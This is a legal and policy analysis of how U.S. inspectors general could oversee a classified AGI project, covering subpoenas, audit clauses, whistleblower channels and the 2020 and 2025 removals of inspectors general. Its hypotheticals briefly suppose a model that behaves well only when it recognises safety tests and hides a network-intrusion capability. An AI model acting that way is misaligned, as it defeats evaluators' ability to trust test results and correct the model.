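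Congress put much of the broader bill into the annual defense act of December 2022 but left the subpoena power out. The power might not have helped with intelligence programs, because the bill amended the Inspector General Act, while the Intelligence Community and CIA IGs have separate statutes. CIGIE now asks Congress to give the power to IGs under those statutes too. But the power was not among the three main requests in CIGIE's *Council of the Inspectors General Legislative Priorities* (2025), so IGs don't seem to expect it soon.

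The IGs who can subpoena testimony seem to do so rarely. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Veterans Affairs IG issued two testimonial subpoenas in roughly its first four months with the power. CIGIE treats such restraint as evidence that IGs can be trusted with the power. The Service noted that limited use could also make it harder to justify new procedures. The power can still be useful when it is rarely used, because some witnesses will agree to talk once they know that an IG can compel them.

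### What happens when a company refuses

An IG can't punish anyone for ignoring a subpoena. Only a federal district court can order the recipient to comply, and the recipient risks a contempt penalty only by defying that order.

The Defense IG's lawyers try to anticipate that stage, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Inspector General Subpoena Reference Guide* (2023). Before signing a documentary subpoena, they check that the office has authority over the matter, that the records are reasonably relevant and that the demand is not too broad or burdensome. For an audit, the government must not already have the records, and the auditors must have tried any reasonable, practicable alternatives.

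Investigators then have five business days to serve the subpoena, usually in person or by registered or certified mail. A company cooperating in good faith can get more time. When it delivers the records, it must sign a certificate stating that it has handed over everything the subpoena covers. If the company refuses to comply, the IG's lawyers may try to persuade it. If that fails, they help the investigator prepare a sworn statement for the court and, with the IG's agreement, send the case to the Justice Department.

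An IG therefore depends on the Attorney General to enforce a subpoena. That is seldom a problem when a supplier has overcharged the Navy. But in a national AGI project, the IG might have to ask the Justice Department to sue a company for withholding records that the White House also wanted to keep from the IG.

If the case reaches a judge, the IG will probably win. Since *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), courts have generally enforced an agency's subpoena if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is reasonably relevant. The IG doesn't need to show probable cause, the standard for a search warrant. In 1986 a federal appeals court upheld a Defense IG subpoena for Westinghouse's internal audit papers. An AI developer's private safety evaluations are fairly similar to those papers.

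A company could argue that the IG has exceeded an IG's role. In 1993 another appeals court refused to enforce a subpoena from the Railroad Retirement Board's IG, who was trying to audit a railroad's compliance with the rules. The court held that routine compliance audits were the agency's job. An IG might lose on the same ground after demanding a developer's logs every month to check that its models were safe. The IG would have a much better case if the logs were needed to find out whether the agency had supervised the developer properly.

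Lawyer–client privilege could also keep some records from an inspector general. If a developer's lawyers commissioned its safety tests, the company might claim that the reports were confidential legal advice. It would have a harder time withholding the raw logs, because privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. Trade secrecy is a weaker ground for refusal, because courts can order a company to produce trade secrets while limiting who sees them, and a federal employee who leaks them can go to prison.

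Other limits matter more for AI than for ordinary procurement. The DoD Office of Inspector General doesn't allow subpoenas for lists or documents that don't already exist, so it couldn't use one to make a developer rerun a safety test. The office also doesn't normally approve subpoenas for the contents of communications, which might complicate a request for users' conversations with a model. If the records are abroad, investigators must serve someone in the United States, such as a subsidiary or the company's agent.

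There seem to be no published figures on how long enforcement takes. A contested case can easily last months, and an appeal can extend it past a year. Someone who destroys logs to hinder an IG can be prosecuted for obstruction, but a developer that deletes old logs on a normal schedule before it hears from the IG has probably done nothing illegal.

An agency head may also prohibit a subpoena before the inspector general serves it or, in the case of the Director of National Intelligence, prohibit the audit that requires it.

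### Audit clauses in contracts

An IG may not need a subpoena if the contract grants access. In many negotiated contracts, a standard clause lets the contracting officer's representatives examine the company's cost records. It also lets GAO see records directly related to the contract and interview the company's current employees. Larger contractors have often had to promise full cooperation with government auditors and investigators, although sellers of commercial products are largely exempt.

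These clauses suit disputes about money. An auditor could use them to check whether a developer had billed for the right number of processor hours. They less clearly cover records of how a model behaved in testing. If the company trained the model at its own expense and sells the government access to it as a commercial service, it could plausibly argue that the training logs are unrelated to the contract.

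The Defense Department can also buy AI through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most procurement rules. In June 2025 it made one with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, for prototypes of AI tools for military and administrative work. The parties to these agreements can negotiate their own audit terms. Congress has generally required larger prototype agreements to give GAO access to records, but that requirement doesn't give an IG the same right.

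A contract clause written for AI could name the IG, require the developer to keep its logs for a fixed period, and give the IG's staff access to the developer's engineers. It could also let the staff test the model, which they couldn't do with a documentary subpoena. The agency would have to ask for these terms before signing, and if it is under orders to buy quickly, it may not want to spend weeks negotiating them. Without such a clause, the subpoena is the only way to get records from an unwilling company. Even a good clause would bind only the company, so it wouldn't oblige former employees to give interviews.

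### The same request from two inspectors general

Suppose a company has trained a model for a classified program, and an IG suspects that the model behaved well in safety tests only because it recognized them as tests. The logs that might settle the question are on the company's servers. The government's project director, who approved the model for use, resigned last month.

If the model belongs to a Defense Department special access program, the Defense IG would first ask the company for the logs, citing the contract if it has a suitable clause. If the company refused, the IG could subpoena them. Even a description of the logs could be classified, so if the company's usual records custodian were not read in to the program, the IG would need to find someone who was. A cooperative company might deliver the logs within weeks.

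The IG could also subpoena the former director after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice. The director would have to appear but could decline to give answers that might be incriminating. If asked about conversations with the White House, the director might face the same claim of privilege that kept witnesses from answering such questions in the JEDI review. The Defense Secretary could forbid either subpoena. If nobody intervened, the IG could have the logs and an interview transcript in a month or two.

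Now suppose an intelligence agency runs the program and the Intelligence Community IG opens the review. This IG can subpoena the logs in much the same way, and would have to describe the use of that power in the next semiannual report. The IG can also interview the company's current engineers.

The former project director can decline to talk. The IG could read the director's old emails and interview colleagues, which might be enough if the director had explained the decision to someone. If there were signs of a crime, the Justice Department could put the director before a grand jury. But ignoring a bad test result isn't necessarily a crime, and grand jury secrecy rules might keep the testimony from the IG.

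If the National Security Agency ran the program, the Defense IG would also have jurisdiction and could subpoena the director as part of a separate review. That option wouldn't exist if the CIA ran it. But the U.S. Code requires the CIA's IG to tell the intelligence committees immediately when an investigation should focus on someone who held one of the agency's top posts, even if that person has left. The committees can issue their own subpoenas, so they could question the director if enough of their members wanted to.

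## How do insiders' complaints reach an inspector general and Congress?

In a compartmented program, an inspector general (IG) often depends on an insider to report that something is wrong. When John Helgerson was the CIA's IG, that insider was the head of clandestine operations. An engineer who thinks a secret model is dangerous is in a weaker position. The engineer could go to prison for telling a journalist, and the engineer's member of Congress probably isn't cleared to hear the details.

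In 1998 Congress created a lawful way for intelligence employees and contractors to send it an "urgent concern", a legal category of serious complaint, through an inspector general.

### The urgent concern procedure

The rules for the Intelligence Community IG appear in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, War and National Defense*. Anyone who works for an intelligence agency can use the procedure, including people on loan from elsewhere and the staff of contractors. In December 2024 Congress added former employees, for matters that arose while they worked there. The complaint must concern one of the following:

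- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, deficiency, or violation of a law or executive order in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security, and differences of opinion about public policy don't count.
- A false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or a deliberate withholding of such a fact.
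- Reprisal, or a threat of it, against someone who reported an urgent concern.

The employee complains in writing, or the IG writes down a spoken complaint. Once the employee confirms that they intend to go to Congress, the IG has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The IG sends the complaint and the decision to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward them to the intelligence committees.

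If the IG doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee can still contact the committees directly, but must first notify the Director, through the IG, and then get and follow the Director's instructions on how to do it securely. The statute sets no deadline for giving those instructions, and it bars courts from reviewing any "action taken" by the Director or the IG under the procedure. While waiting, the employee may tell the committees that a complaint exists and when they made it.

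Staff and contractors of the National Security Agency and the three other defense intelligence agencies can instead complain to the Defense IG under a parallel section, set out in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*. As a safeguard, that section requires an agency head who decides that a complaint creates a conflict of interest to return it to the IG, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, for a defense agency, the Secretary of Defense. The Intelligence Community statute has no equivalent safeguard for a complaint about the Director.

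Few complaints reach Congress. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists seven complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and the office sent none of them to Congress. The office found that three were not urgent concerns and that two complainants were ineligible. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open.

One of the ineligible complainants alleged that a defense contractor had used Top Secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries. The complainant's employer had no qualifying tie to an intelligence agency, so the IG couldn't use the urgent concern procedure and instead referred the matter to the Defense IG and two law enforcement agencies. An AI company's employees would also be ineligible if the company worked only for parts of the government outside the intelligence agencies.

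Fourteen days is also a short time to check a claim about a compartmented program. The IG's office has no direct technical access to most records outside the Director's own office, so it must often ask for them through parts of an agency that may have close ties to the people under suspicion. In one of the rejected cases, the complainant lacked first-hand knowledge of officials' intentions and had no documents to support the claim. The office received more evidence after the 14 days and said it might pursue the matter under its broader powers.

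### Protection from reprisal

The IG must keep the complainant's identity confidential, unless disclosing it is unavoidable during the investigation or a Justice Department official needs it to decide on a prosecution. The statute forbids reprisal against an employee for a complaint, unless the employee knew it was false or made it with willful disregard for the truth. Other laws extend protection to contractors' staff and forbid agencies from revoking a security clearance in retaliation. Keeping the clearance matters most to many complainants, because without one they can't do classified work for any employer.

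Enforcement of the protections against reprisal mostly stays inside the executive branch. An employee who alleges reprisal complains first to their own agency, whose IG usually investigates. If that fails, the employee can ask the Intelligence Community IG to convene an external review panel, normally of three IGs. The panel can recommend that the agency reinstate the employee, but the agency head decides whether to do it. The main law against reprisal in intelligence jobs leaves enforcement to the President and gives employees no explicit right to sue.

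The process is slow. The Intelligence Community Inspector General had 28 requests for review panels under evaluation at the end of March 2026, and had closed three in six months. The office also completed six reprisal investigations in that period, partly substantiating one allegation and rejecting the other five. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023, so those four probably took about two years or more.

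A contractor's employee can face retaliation from both the agency and the company. In one of the rejected cases, a contractor alleged that two officials had cut off their access to computer systems and recommended that the company drop them. Defense contractors' employees have stronger protection if their work is unrelated to intelligence. They can complain to the Defense IG, the Department can order the company to reinstate them, and they can sue if the Department refuses or takes too long.

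### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 12 August 2019, an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election. The complaint centered on a 25 July phone call that the employee had not heard. Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community IG, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August, the last of the 14 days he had to review it and pass it on.

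Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint to Congress, but he asked the Justice Department for advice instead of sending it. In a letter of 9 September, Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed and that Maguire was withholding it, but did not reveal what it was about (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019).

The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) explained the advice on the grounds that a President's call to a foreign leader was not an "intelligence activity" under the Director's authority, so the Director had no duty to forward the complaint. Atkinson had reasoned that the Director's responsibilities included foreign interference in elections. The Department's reading of "intelligence activity" was at least plausible, but the statute required the Director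 to forward what the IG sent and did not provide for a second opinion. That October, dozens of IGs signed a letter from their council asking the Department to withdraw or change its opinion because it would discourage whistleblowers.

The committees received the complaint on 25 September, after a subpoena and a unanimous Senate resolution. The White House released its record of the call the same day. The House impeached Trump that December, the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and he removed Atkinson two months later.

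Congress then changed the law, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. In March 2022 it gave the IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. In December 2022 it dropped the requirement that the intelligence activity fall under the Director's authority. A Director who repeated Maguire's refusal would now have a much weaker legal argument.

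Atkinson's decision is still disputed. In a 2026 press release, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) accused him of exceeding his jurisdiction and relying on second-hand testimony. The complainant had no first-hand knowledge of the call, but the statute doesn't require any, and the White House's own record showed that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Biden. ACLJ, a conservative legal group that supports the criticism of Atkinson, reported that the current IG, Christopher Fox, had announced a review of the whole whistleblower process.

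### The complaint about Director Gabbard

The second case began in April 2025, when an intelligence employee sent the IG's office a one-page complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. The chronology comes mostly from the employee's lawyers, in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), which quotes the IG's letters. The employee left compartmented information out of the first version because they didn't know who would read it. They completed the complaint on 21 May, after investigators asked for the underlying evidence.

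The complaint alleged that, for political purposes, someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The intelligence report was partly about an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*.

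On 4 June, the acting IG, Tamara Johnson, concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she couldn't tell whether they were credible. The employee learned this on 6 June and said the same day that they wanted to go to the intelligence committees. Johnson's office immediately asked Gabbard's office for the security instructions the law requires.

On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still couldn't assess the second. The IG must tell a complainant about each step within three days, but Whistleblower Aid said that the employee didn't learn of this decision until February 2026. The decision didn't affect the employee's right to approach Congress, and the IG's office kept asking for the instructions at least once a month.

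Fox became IG in October. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that he met Gabbard in December, and that she told him she hadn't known about the problem and would provide the instructions as soon as practicable. On 2 February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the complaint existed. That week, Fox's office hand-delivered a redacted copy to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees). They could read it but not keep it or take notes.

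According to CBS News, Fox attributed the delay to the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and the wait for the Senate to confirm officials in Gabbard's office. He called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern. He also wrote that he would not have found an urgent concern himself but had to respect Johnson's decision.

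Gabbard denied hiding anything. She said she had first seen the complaint about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to decide how to share it. She said the IG's office had kept it in a safe because the employee had included sensitive intelligence. She argued that the 21-day timetable applies only to complaints that are urgent and credible. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, insisted that the timetable had applied and accused her of trying "to bury" the complaint.

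*Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* (Klepper, 2026) reports that the Republican chairs of both committees rejected the complaint. Senator Tom Cotton agreed with Johnson that it wasn't credible and thought it was an attempt by Trump's critics to undermine policies they disliked. Andrew Bakaj, one of the employee's lawyers, replied that nobody could fairly reach that conclusion from such a heavily redacted copy.

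Gabbard was probably right about the 21 days. The statute is ambiguous, but under the IG's own flowchart, only credible complaints go to the Director for forwarding. That doesn't excuse the missing instructions, which the law requires when the IG has not found a complaint credible. Almost eight months passed between the request and the delivery to the Gang of Eight, and the shutdown accounts for only 43 days. It is harder to say whether anyone delayed on purpose. According to Fox's letter, Gabbard claimed that her acting general counsel had never told her the instructions were outstanding.

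The dispute continued after the delivery because the employee wanted to meet the full committees. Newsday reported that Gabbard's general counsel warned that the employee or the lawyer could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material in a briefing. The lawyers threatened to sue for the instructions. They might argue that the ban on judicial review covers only an "action", not a failure to act.

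The employee still had no instructions on 24 February, according to a letter to Gabbard from Warner and Representative Jim Himes (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Gabbard's office had also refused to show the Gang of Eight the unredacted intelligence report, citing executive privilege, which the two Democrats called unprecedented. Gabbard left office in June (Bolt, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*). No public record seems to show whether the employee ever met the committees.

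### Would an AI safety concern qualify?

Suppose an engineer on a secret intelligence program finds that managers changed a model's test results to hide a failure. This easily fits the definition, because falsifying a safety test is an abuse in the operation of an intelligence activity. If the agency gave Congress the false result, the complaint also qualifies as a report of a false statement to Congress. The engineer could probably prove it by comparing the original results with the altered ones.

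A hidden capability is a harder case. Suppose a model can break into networks but performs badly whenever it recognizes a test. The engineer doesn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct, because the law covers a serious "problem" or "deficiency". Managers might reply that the engineer is only interpreting ambiguous results differently, but the exclusion for differences of opinion applies to public policy, so a technical disagreement should still qualify. The IG would then have 14 days to judge the claim, probably without anyone on staff who both had access to the program and knew how to test a model.

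An unlawful instruction, such as one telling a model to search Americans' messages without legal authority, would violate a law or an executive order. But there is a discouraging precedent. The Intelligence Community Inspector General rejected a complaint alleging that an intelligence employee had told a subordinate to collect information on Americans illegally. The IG found no urgent concern, partly because no collection had taken place and no records supported the claim. If the model's instructions were written in plain text, the engineer could point to them. If developers had trained the behavior into the weights and nothing had triggered it yet, the complaint might fail for similar reasons.

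In all three examples, the program is an intelligence activity. If the Energy Department or an ordinary military command ran a national AGI project, its managers could argue that the procedure didn't apply. The engineer could still complain to that department's IG, but no statute would set a timetable for getting it to Congress.

### Employees of AI developers

The people who build a model at a private company may have no connection to its classified uses. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated, so these laws might not protect people who reported them.

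Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would bar companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who report an AI security vulnerability, a violation of federal law, or a failure to deal with a serious danger to public safety or national security. An employee could complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department took more than 180 days to decide. Congress does not seem to have passed the bill.

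California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 2026 has protected certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person at the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovered a problem while working on something else might not qualify.

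A federal IG should count as a "federal authority", so a safety researcher in California could report a dangerous model to the Defense IG and have some protection from dismissal. But a state can't authorize anyone to disclose classified information, and it can't stop a federal agency from revoking a clearance. Once the researcher joins a compartmented program, their protection depends mainly on the federal rules.

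## What happened when inspectors general were removed in 2020 and 2025?

An engineer who reports a problem in a secret program has some legal protection from reprisal, but the inspector general (IG) who takes up the complaint has less. A President can remove a Senate-confirmed IG for any reason, as long as he tells Congress in advance and explains why. President Trump removed or displaced five IGs within six weeks in 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 in one evening without notifying Congress, and no court is known to have ordered a remedy.

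Earlier Presidents had also removed or tried to remove IGs. Ronald Reagan dismissed 16 when he took office in 1981, but rehired five after Congress objected. George H. W. Bush asked all of them to resign in 1989, then withdrew the request. In 2008 Congress began to require 30 days' notice of a removal. The next year, Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the IG of the agency that runs AmeriCorps, and at first said only that he had lost confidence in him. Walpin challenged his removal in court and lost.

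### The removals of 2020

| Inspector general | Date | What Trump did | Work that drew attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson, Intelligence Community | 3 April | Dismissed him | Had told Congress about the 2019 Ukraine complaint |
| Glenn Fine, Defense (acting) | 7 April | Named a different acting IG | Was due to lead oversight of pandemic spending |
| Christi Grimm, Health and Human Services (acting) | 1 May | Announced a nominee for the permanent post | Had reported severe shortages in hospitals |
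| Steve Linick, State | 15 May | Dismissed him | Was investigating Secretary of State Mike Pompeo |
| Mitch Behm, Transportation (acting) | 15 May | Named a different acting IG | His office was looking into whether Secretary Elaine Chao had favored Kentucky |

Only Atkinson and Linick lost permanent posts. Trump told Congress late on a Friday that he had "lost confidence" in Atkinson. The law delayed the removal for 30 days, but Trump put Atkinson on leave at once. The next day Trump left little doubt about his motive when he complained that Atkinson had done a "terrible job" and had taken "a fake report" to Congress.

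The White House said Trump had dismissed Linick at Pompeo's request. Linick's office was looking into whether Pompeo had used government employees for personal errands and declared a false emergency to get around limits on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Pompeo said he couldn't have been retaliating because he hadn't known about the investigations, but he later acknowledged he had answered written questions for one of them.

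The other three were acting IGs, who run an office while the permanent post is vacant. The notice rule covered dismissals, not the choice of a different person to fill a vacancy. Fine, who as the Justice Department's IG had waited years for access to the warrantless surveillance program, went back to being the Defense Department's deputy IG. But only IGs could serve on the committee overseeing about $2 trillion in pandemic spending, so he lost the chance to lead it. He resigned a few weeks later.

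Grimm's case was the mildest. Her office surveyed 323 hospitals and reported shortages of tests and protective equipment. Trump called the report "wrong" and "Another Fake Dossier", then announced a nominee for inspector general of her department. The Senate never confirmed the nominee. Grimm kept running the office and later became its permanent IG.

At the Transportation Department, Trump gave Behm's role to Howard Elliott, who kept his job running one of the department's agencies, so he worked for Chao while overseeing 13 investigations and 11 audits that involved her office. Linick's replacement, Stephen Akard, ran an office in the State Department. After Akard left that August, the next person to take over from outside the inspector general's office was the serving US ambassador to Turkmenistan. These appointments may have threatened the offices' work more than the dismissals did, since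 a friendly replacement can let an investigation lapse without anyone ordering it to stop.

### The 2022 amendments

In December 2022 Congress tightened the rules for dismissing and replacing inspectors general. A President must now give Congress the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days before removing one. A federal judge later linked this wording to Trump's first-term dismissals, for which he had given no reason beyond a "loss of confidence", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law when ousting*.

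Congress also tried to stop Presidents from using leave to make a dismissal immediate. Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department IG, explains the rule in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025). During the 30 days, the President can't put the IG on leave unless the IG's presence at work would endanger people, lead to the destruction of evidence, damage government property or "otherwise jeopardize legitimate Government interests". To use one of these grounds, the President must send Congress a report that names it, gives detailed reasons and identifies anyone who looked into the matter. The "legitimate Government interests" ground is broad, but a President whose real reason was an unwelcome audit would find it awkward to justify the leave in the report.

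The third change limits who can fill a vacancy. The President can replace an acting IG only with someone who already works in an IG's office, as Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* explained. That would have ruled out Elliott, Akard and the ambassador. Fine probably still would have lost his role, because his replacement was already the IG of the Environmental Protection Agency.

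House Democrats proposed in May 2020 that a President could remove an IG only for just cause, but the law Congress passed required only a fuller explanation. The statutes for the Intelligence Community and CIA IGs have their own removal clauses, which require the President to notify the intelligence committees in writing.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On the evening of Friday 24 January 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, the White House personnel office sent two-sentence emails to inspectors general across the government, dismissing them immediately and citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Most reports put the number dismissed at 17, though counts vary slightly.

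Robert Storch, the Defense IG, was the most important loss for oversight of secret programs. In *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*, Shane (2025) reported that Storch was dismissed along with Michael Missal, the Veterans Affairs IG. Both were among the few IGs with the power to subpoena testimony. The IGs of the State and Energy Departments were also removed.

None of the dismissed IGs whose names became public worked at the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency or the National Reconnaissance Office. Michael Horowitz at Justice and Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security also kept their posts. Little can be concluded from this, since by June the Intelligence Community had only an acting IG, and by September the Senate had confirmed Trump's nominee, Peter Thomson, as the CIA's IG.

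The White House gave the public a harsher explanation than it gave the IGs. It called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had used the justice system against their political enemies, Government Executive reported. It did not say which investigations it meant. Those dismissed included Soskin, whom Trump had nominated in 2020. His removal doesn't fit that description very well and is more consistent with a President who wanted to choose his own people.

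Trump separately dismissed Paul Martin, the IG of the US Agency for International Development, on 11 February, a day after Martin's office published a report criticizing how the administration was dismantling the agency. The timing suggests that the report may have prompted his dismissal, although the administration had already removed so many IGs that Martin might have lost his post anyway.

### *Storch v. Hegseth*

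Eight of the dismissed IGs, including Storch and Missal, sued on 12 February 2025. They argued that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act by not notifying Congress 30 days ahead and by not giving a case-specific reason. They asked the court to declare that the dismissals had no legal effect, to stop their agencies from obstructing their work, and to award back pay.

They also asked for an emergency order reinstating them. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Judge Ana Reyes refused on 14 February after a hearing of about ten minutes, in which she rebuked their lawyers for filing the request and threatened sanctions. In March she asked the IGs what they would gain from reinstatement if they might serve only 30 more days, all on leave. Meanwhile, Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight.

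On 24 September, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, since he had given neither the notice nor the reasons it required. But courts normally grant an injunction only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't compensate for later. In her view, losing 30 days of work didn't meet that test. She added that if she reinstated the IGs, Trump could send Congress a proper notice and lawfully remove them a month later.

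The ruling's logic is hard to fault on what the eight IGs themselves lost, but the notice rule also serves Congress and the people who rely on an agency's audits. Thirty days might be long enough for an IG to finish a report or brief a committee, and back pay doesn't make up for losing that chance. The ruling lets a President skip the notice without having to reinstate anyone, as long as a court measures the harm by the IG's lost time at work.

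Reyes assumed for the sake of argument that the notice rule was constitutional, without deciding the question. The government had argued that the rule intrudes on the President's powers. She also put off the question of back pay. The Supreme Court was about to consider a related dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, and Reyes described the precedents that limit presidential removals as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice". She stayed the case until the Supreme Court ruled.

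That ruling came on 29 June 2026. In July, Reyes told the two sides to request a conference about their planned motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. The conference was due in the week of 24 August, but no decision on the motions seems to have become public by early December, more than 22 months after the dismissals. The remaining dispute is mostly about money. Each IG might get about a month's salary if the court treats the harm as a missing month, or more if it accepts that the dismissals never took legal effect.

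### What the Supreme Court decided about removal

The FTC's statute let a President remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without citing any of these grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the restriction was unconstitutional and that Trump could remove her at will.

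The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) set out the majority's reasoning. The majority held that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to the President alone, so officers who use part of that power must answer to the President, who must be able to remove them. It considered the FTC's work of writing binding rules, judging disputes and suing companies to be executive. The Court therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal at will.

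Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the founders disagreed about removal far more than the majority acknowledged. She also complained that the majority had left too many questions open, including what happens to lower-ranking officers and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the language about removing subordinates was "exceptionally broad".

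*Slaughter* doesn't settle the IGs' case, because the FTC law limited the reasons for which a President could remove someone, while under the Inspector General Act the President can remove an IG for any reason but must explain it and then wait before doing so. Neither side in *Storch* disputes that Trump could remove the IGs. But *Slaughter* probably rules out a law that lets a President remove Senate-confirmed IGs only for cause, unless a court decides that IGs fall outside its reasoning.

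### Can Congress make a President wait?

Soskin lost his own job in the same way as the plaintiffs, but he argues that if a President may remove an executive officer at will, Congress can't force the President to keep that officer for another month. *Slaughter*, which was decided after he wrote his brief, strengthens his premise about at-will removal. A mandatory one-month delay could be worse than a requirement to show cause, because it prevents immediate removal even when there is cause. The limits on leave add to the problem by keeping the dismissed IG at work. Soskin points out that nobody would expect a low-level employee to stay on for a month after being fired.

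Soskin also denies that IGs are minor officials, since they can issue subpoenas and oversee armed agents who carry out searches and make arrests. If nobody could remove an IG, voters could not hold that IG to account. He values independence but thinks it rests on a tradition of Presidents letting IGs stay on, not on law, and that tradition did not protect him.

The argument for Congress is that the rule takes little from the President, who can still remove any IG without anyone's permission. Congress created the office partly to inform itself, so it has a reasonable interest in knowing why an IG is leaving, and in knowing before someone else takes over the files. The Justice Department's lawyers have been inconsistent about requiring reasons. In 1977 they advised that a duty to give Congress reasons would improperly restrict the President, but in 2019 they suggested that such a duty would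 be acceptable if it set no time limit and allowed any reasons.

A second defense of limits on removing IGs depends on an IG's rank. The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, who answer directly to the President, from inferior officers, who have a superior below the President. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the removal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint. In July 2026, a federal judge in Virginia held that *Perkins* still applies after *Slaughter*, in a case about the former chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). The judge asked whether the limits on removing her impeded the President's constitutional duties, and answered "a clear 'no'". A 30-day notice rule would probably pass the same test.

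But *Perkins* most clearly helps officials whom a department head appoints. The President appoints Senate-confirmed IGs, and it is disputed whether they are inferior officers. The plaintiffs in *Storch* pointed to agency heads' "general supervision" of IGs, and even argued that IGs were ordinary employees. Soskin called this a dangerous argument for an IG to make. For decades, IGs have resisted interference by citing a 1994 appeals court ruling that such supervision is only "nominal". If they won their jobs back by insisting that agency heads supervise them, a Secretary could cite that argument the next time an IG refused an order.

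The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day as *Slaughter*. It ruled that the administration should have let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, argue her case when Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed*). A required step before removal is therefore not always unconstitutional. This helps IGs only a little, because the Court based its decision to uphold the governors' protections on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", and IGs date from the 1970s.

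A requirement only to tell Congress the reasons seems likely to survive in court. The 30-day wait is more vulnerable, especially when combined with the limits on leave. If the courts strike down only the wait, Congress would still get an explanation, but perhaps after the IG had left.

*Slaughter* may also weaken the position of IGs appointed by agency heads, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Court left open whether a President can now remove such officials directly. If so, a President could dismiss one of these IGs without first persuading the agency's director.

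### When an inspector general leaves in the middle of an audit

An IG's office can continue its audits after the IG is removed because the staff keep their jobs, their files and their access to compartmented programs, and the deputy normally takes over. The Defense IG's office published its review of the JEDI cloud contract in the same month that Fine lost the acting post. Linick's former office completed both of its inquiries into Pompeo. In August 2020 it found that the emergency arms sales met the legal requirements but that the State Department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians. In April 2021 it found that Pompeo and his wife had broken ethics rules by asking staff to do personal tasks.

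The second report came out 11 months after Linick's removal, by which time Pompeo had left office. It isn't clear how much of that delay the removal caused. Even a short interruption could matter for an audit of a model that an agency plans to use within weeks. A new IG would need time to learn the case and, if the program were compartmented, might need to be read in first. The new IG could also decide that other work was more urgent, without having to give Congress a reason.

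A President who wanted to stop one secret audit might still prefer a formal prohibition to a removal, because an agency head's order to stop an audit can stay classified, while the press reported the removals of 2020 and 2025 almost immediately. But an IG who receives such an order remains in office and can complain to the committees. A dismissed IG loses access to the files and can't tell the public which classified audit was under way. Linick could at least discuss his work with House committees without first finding members cleared for a secret program.

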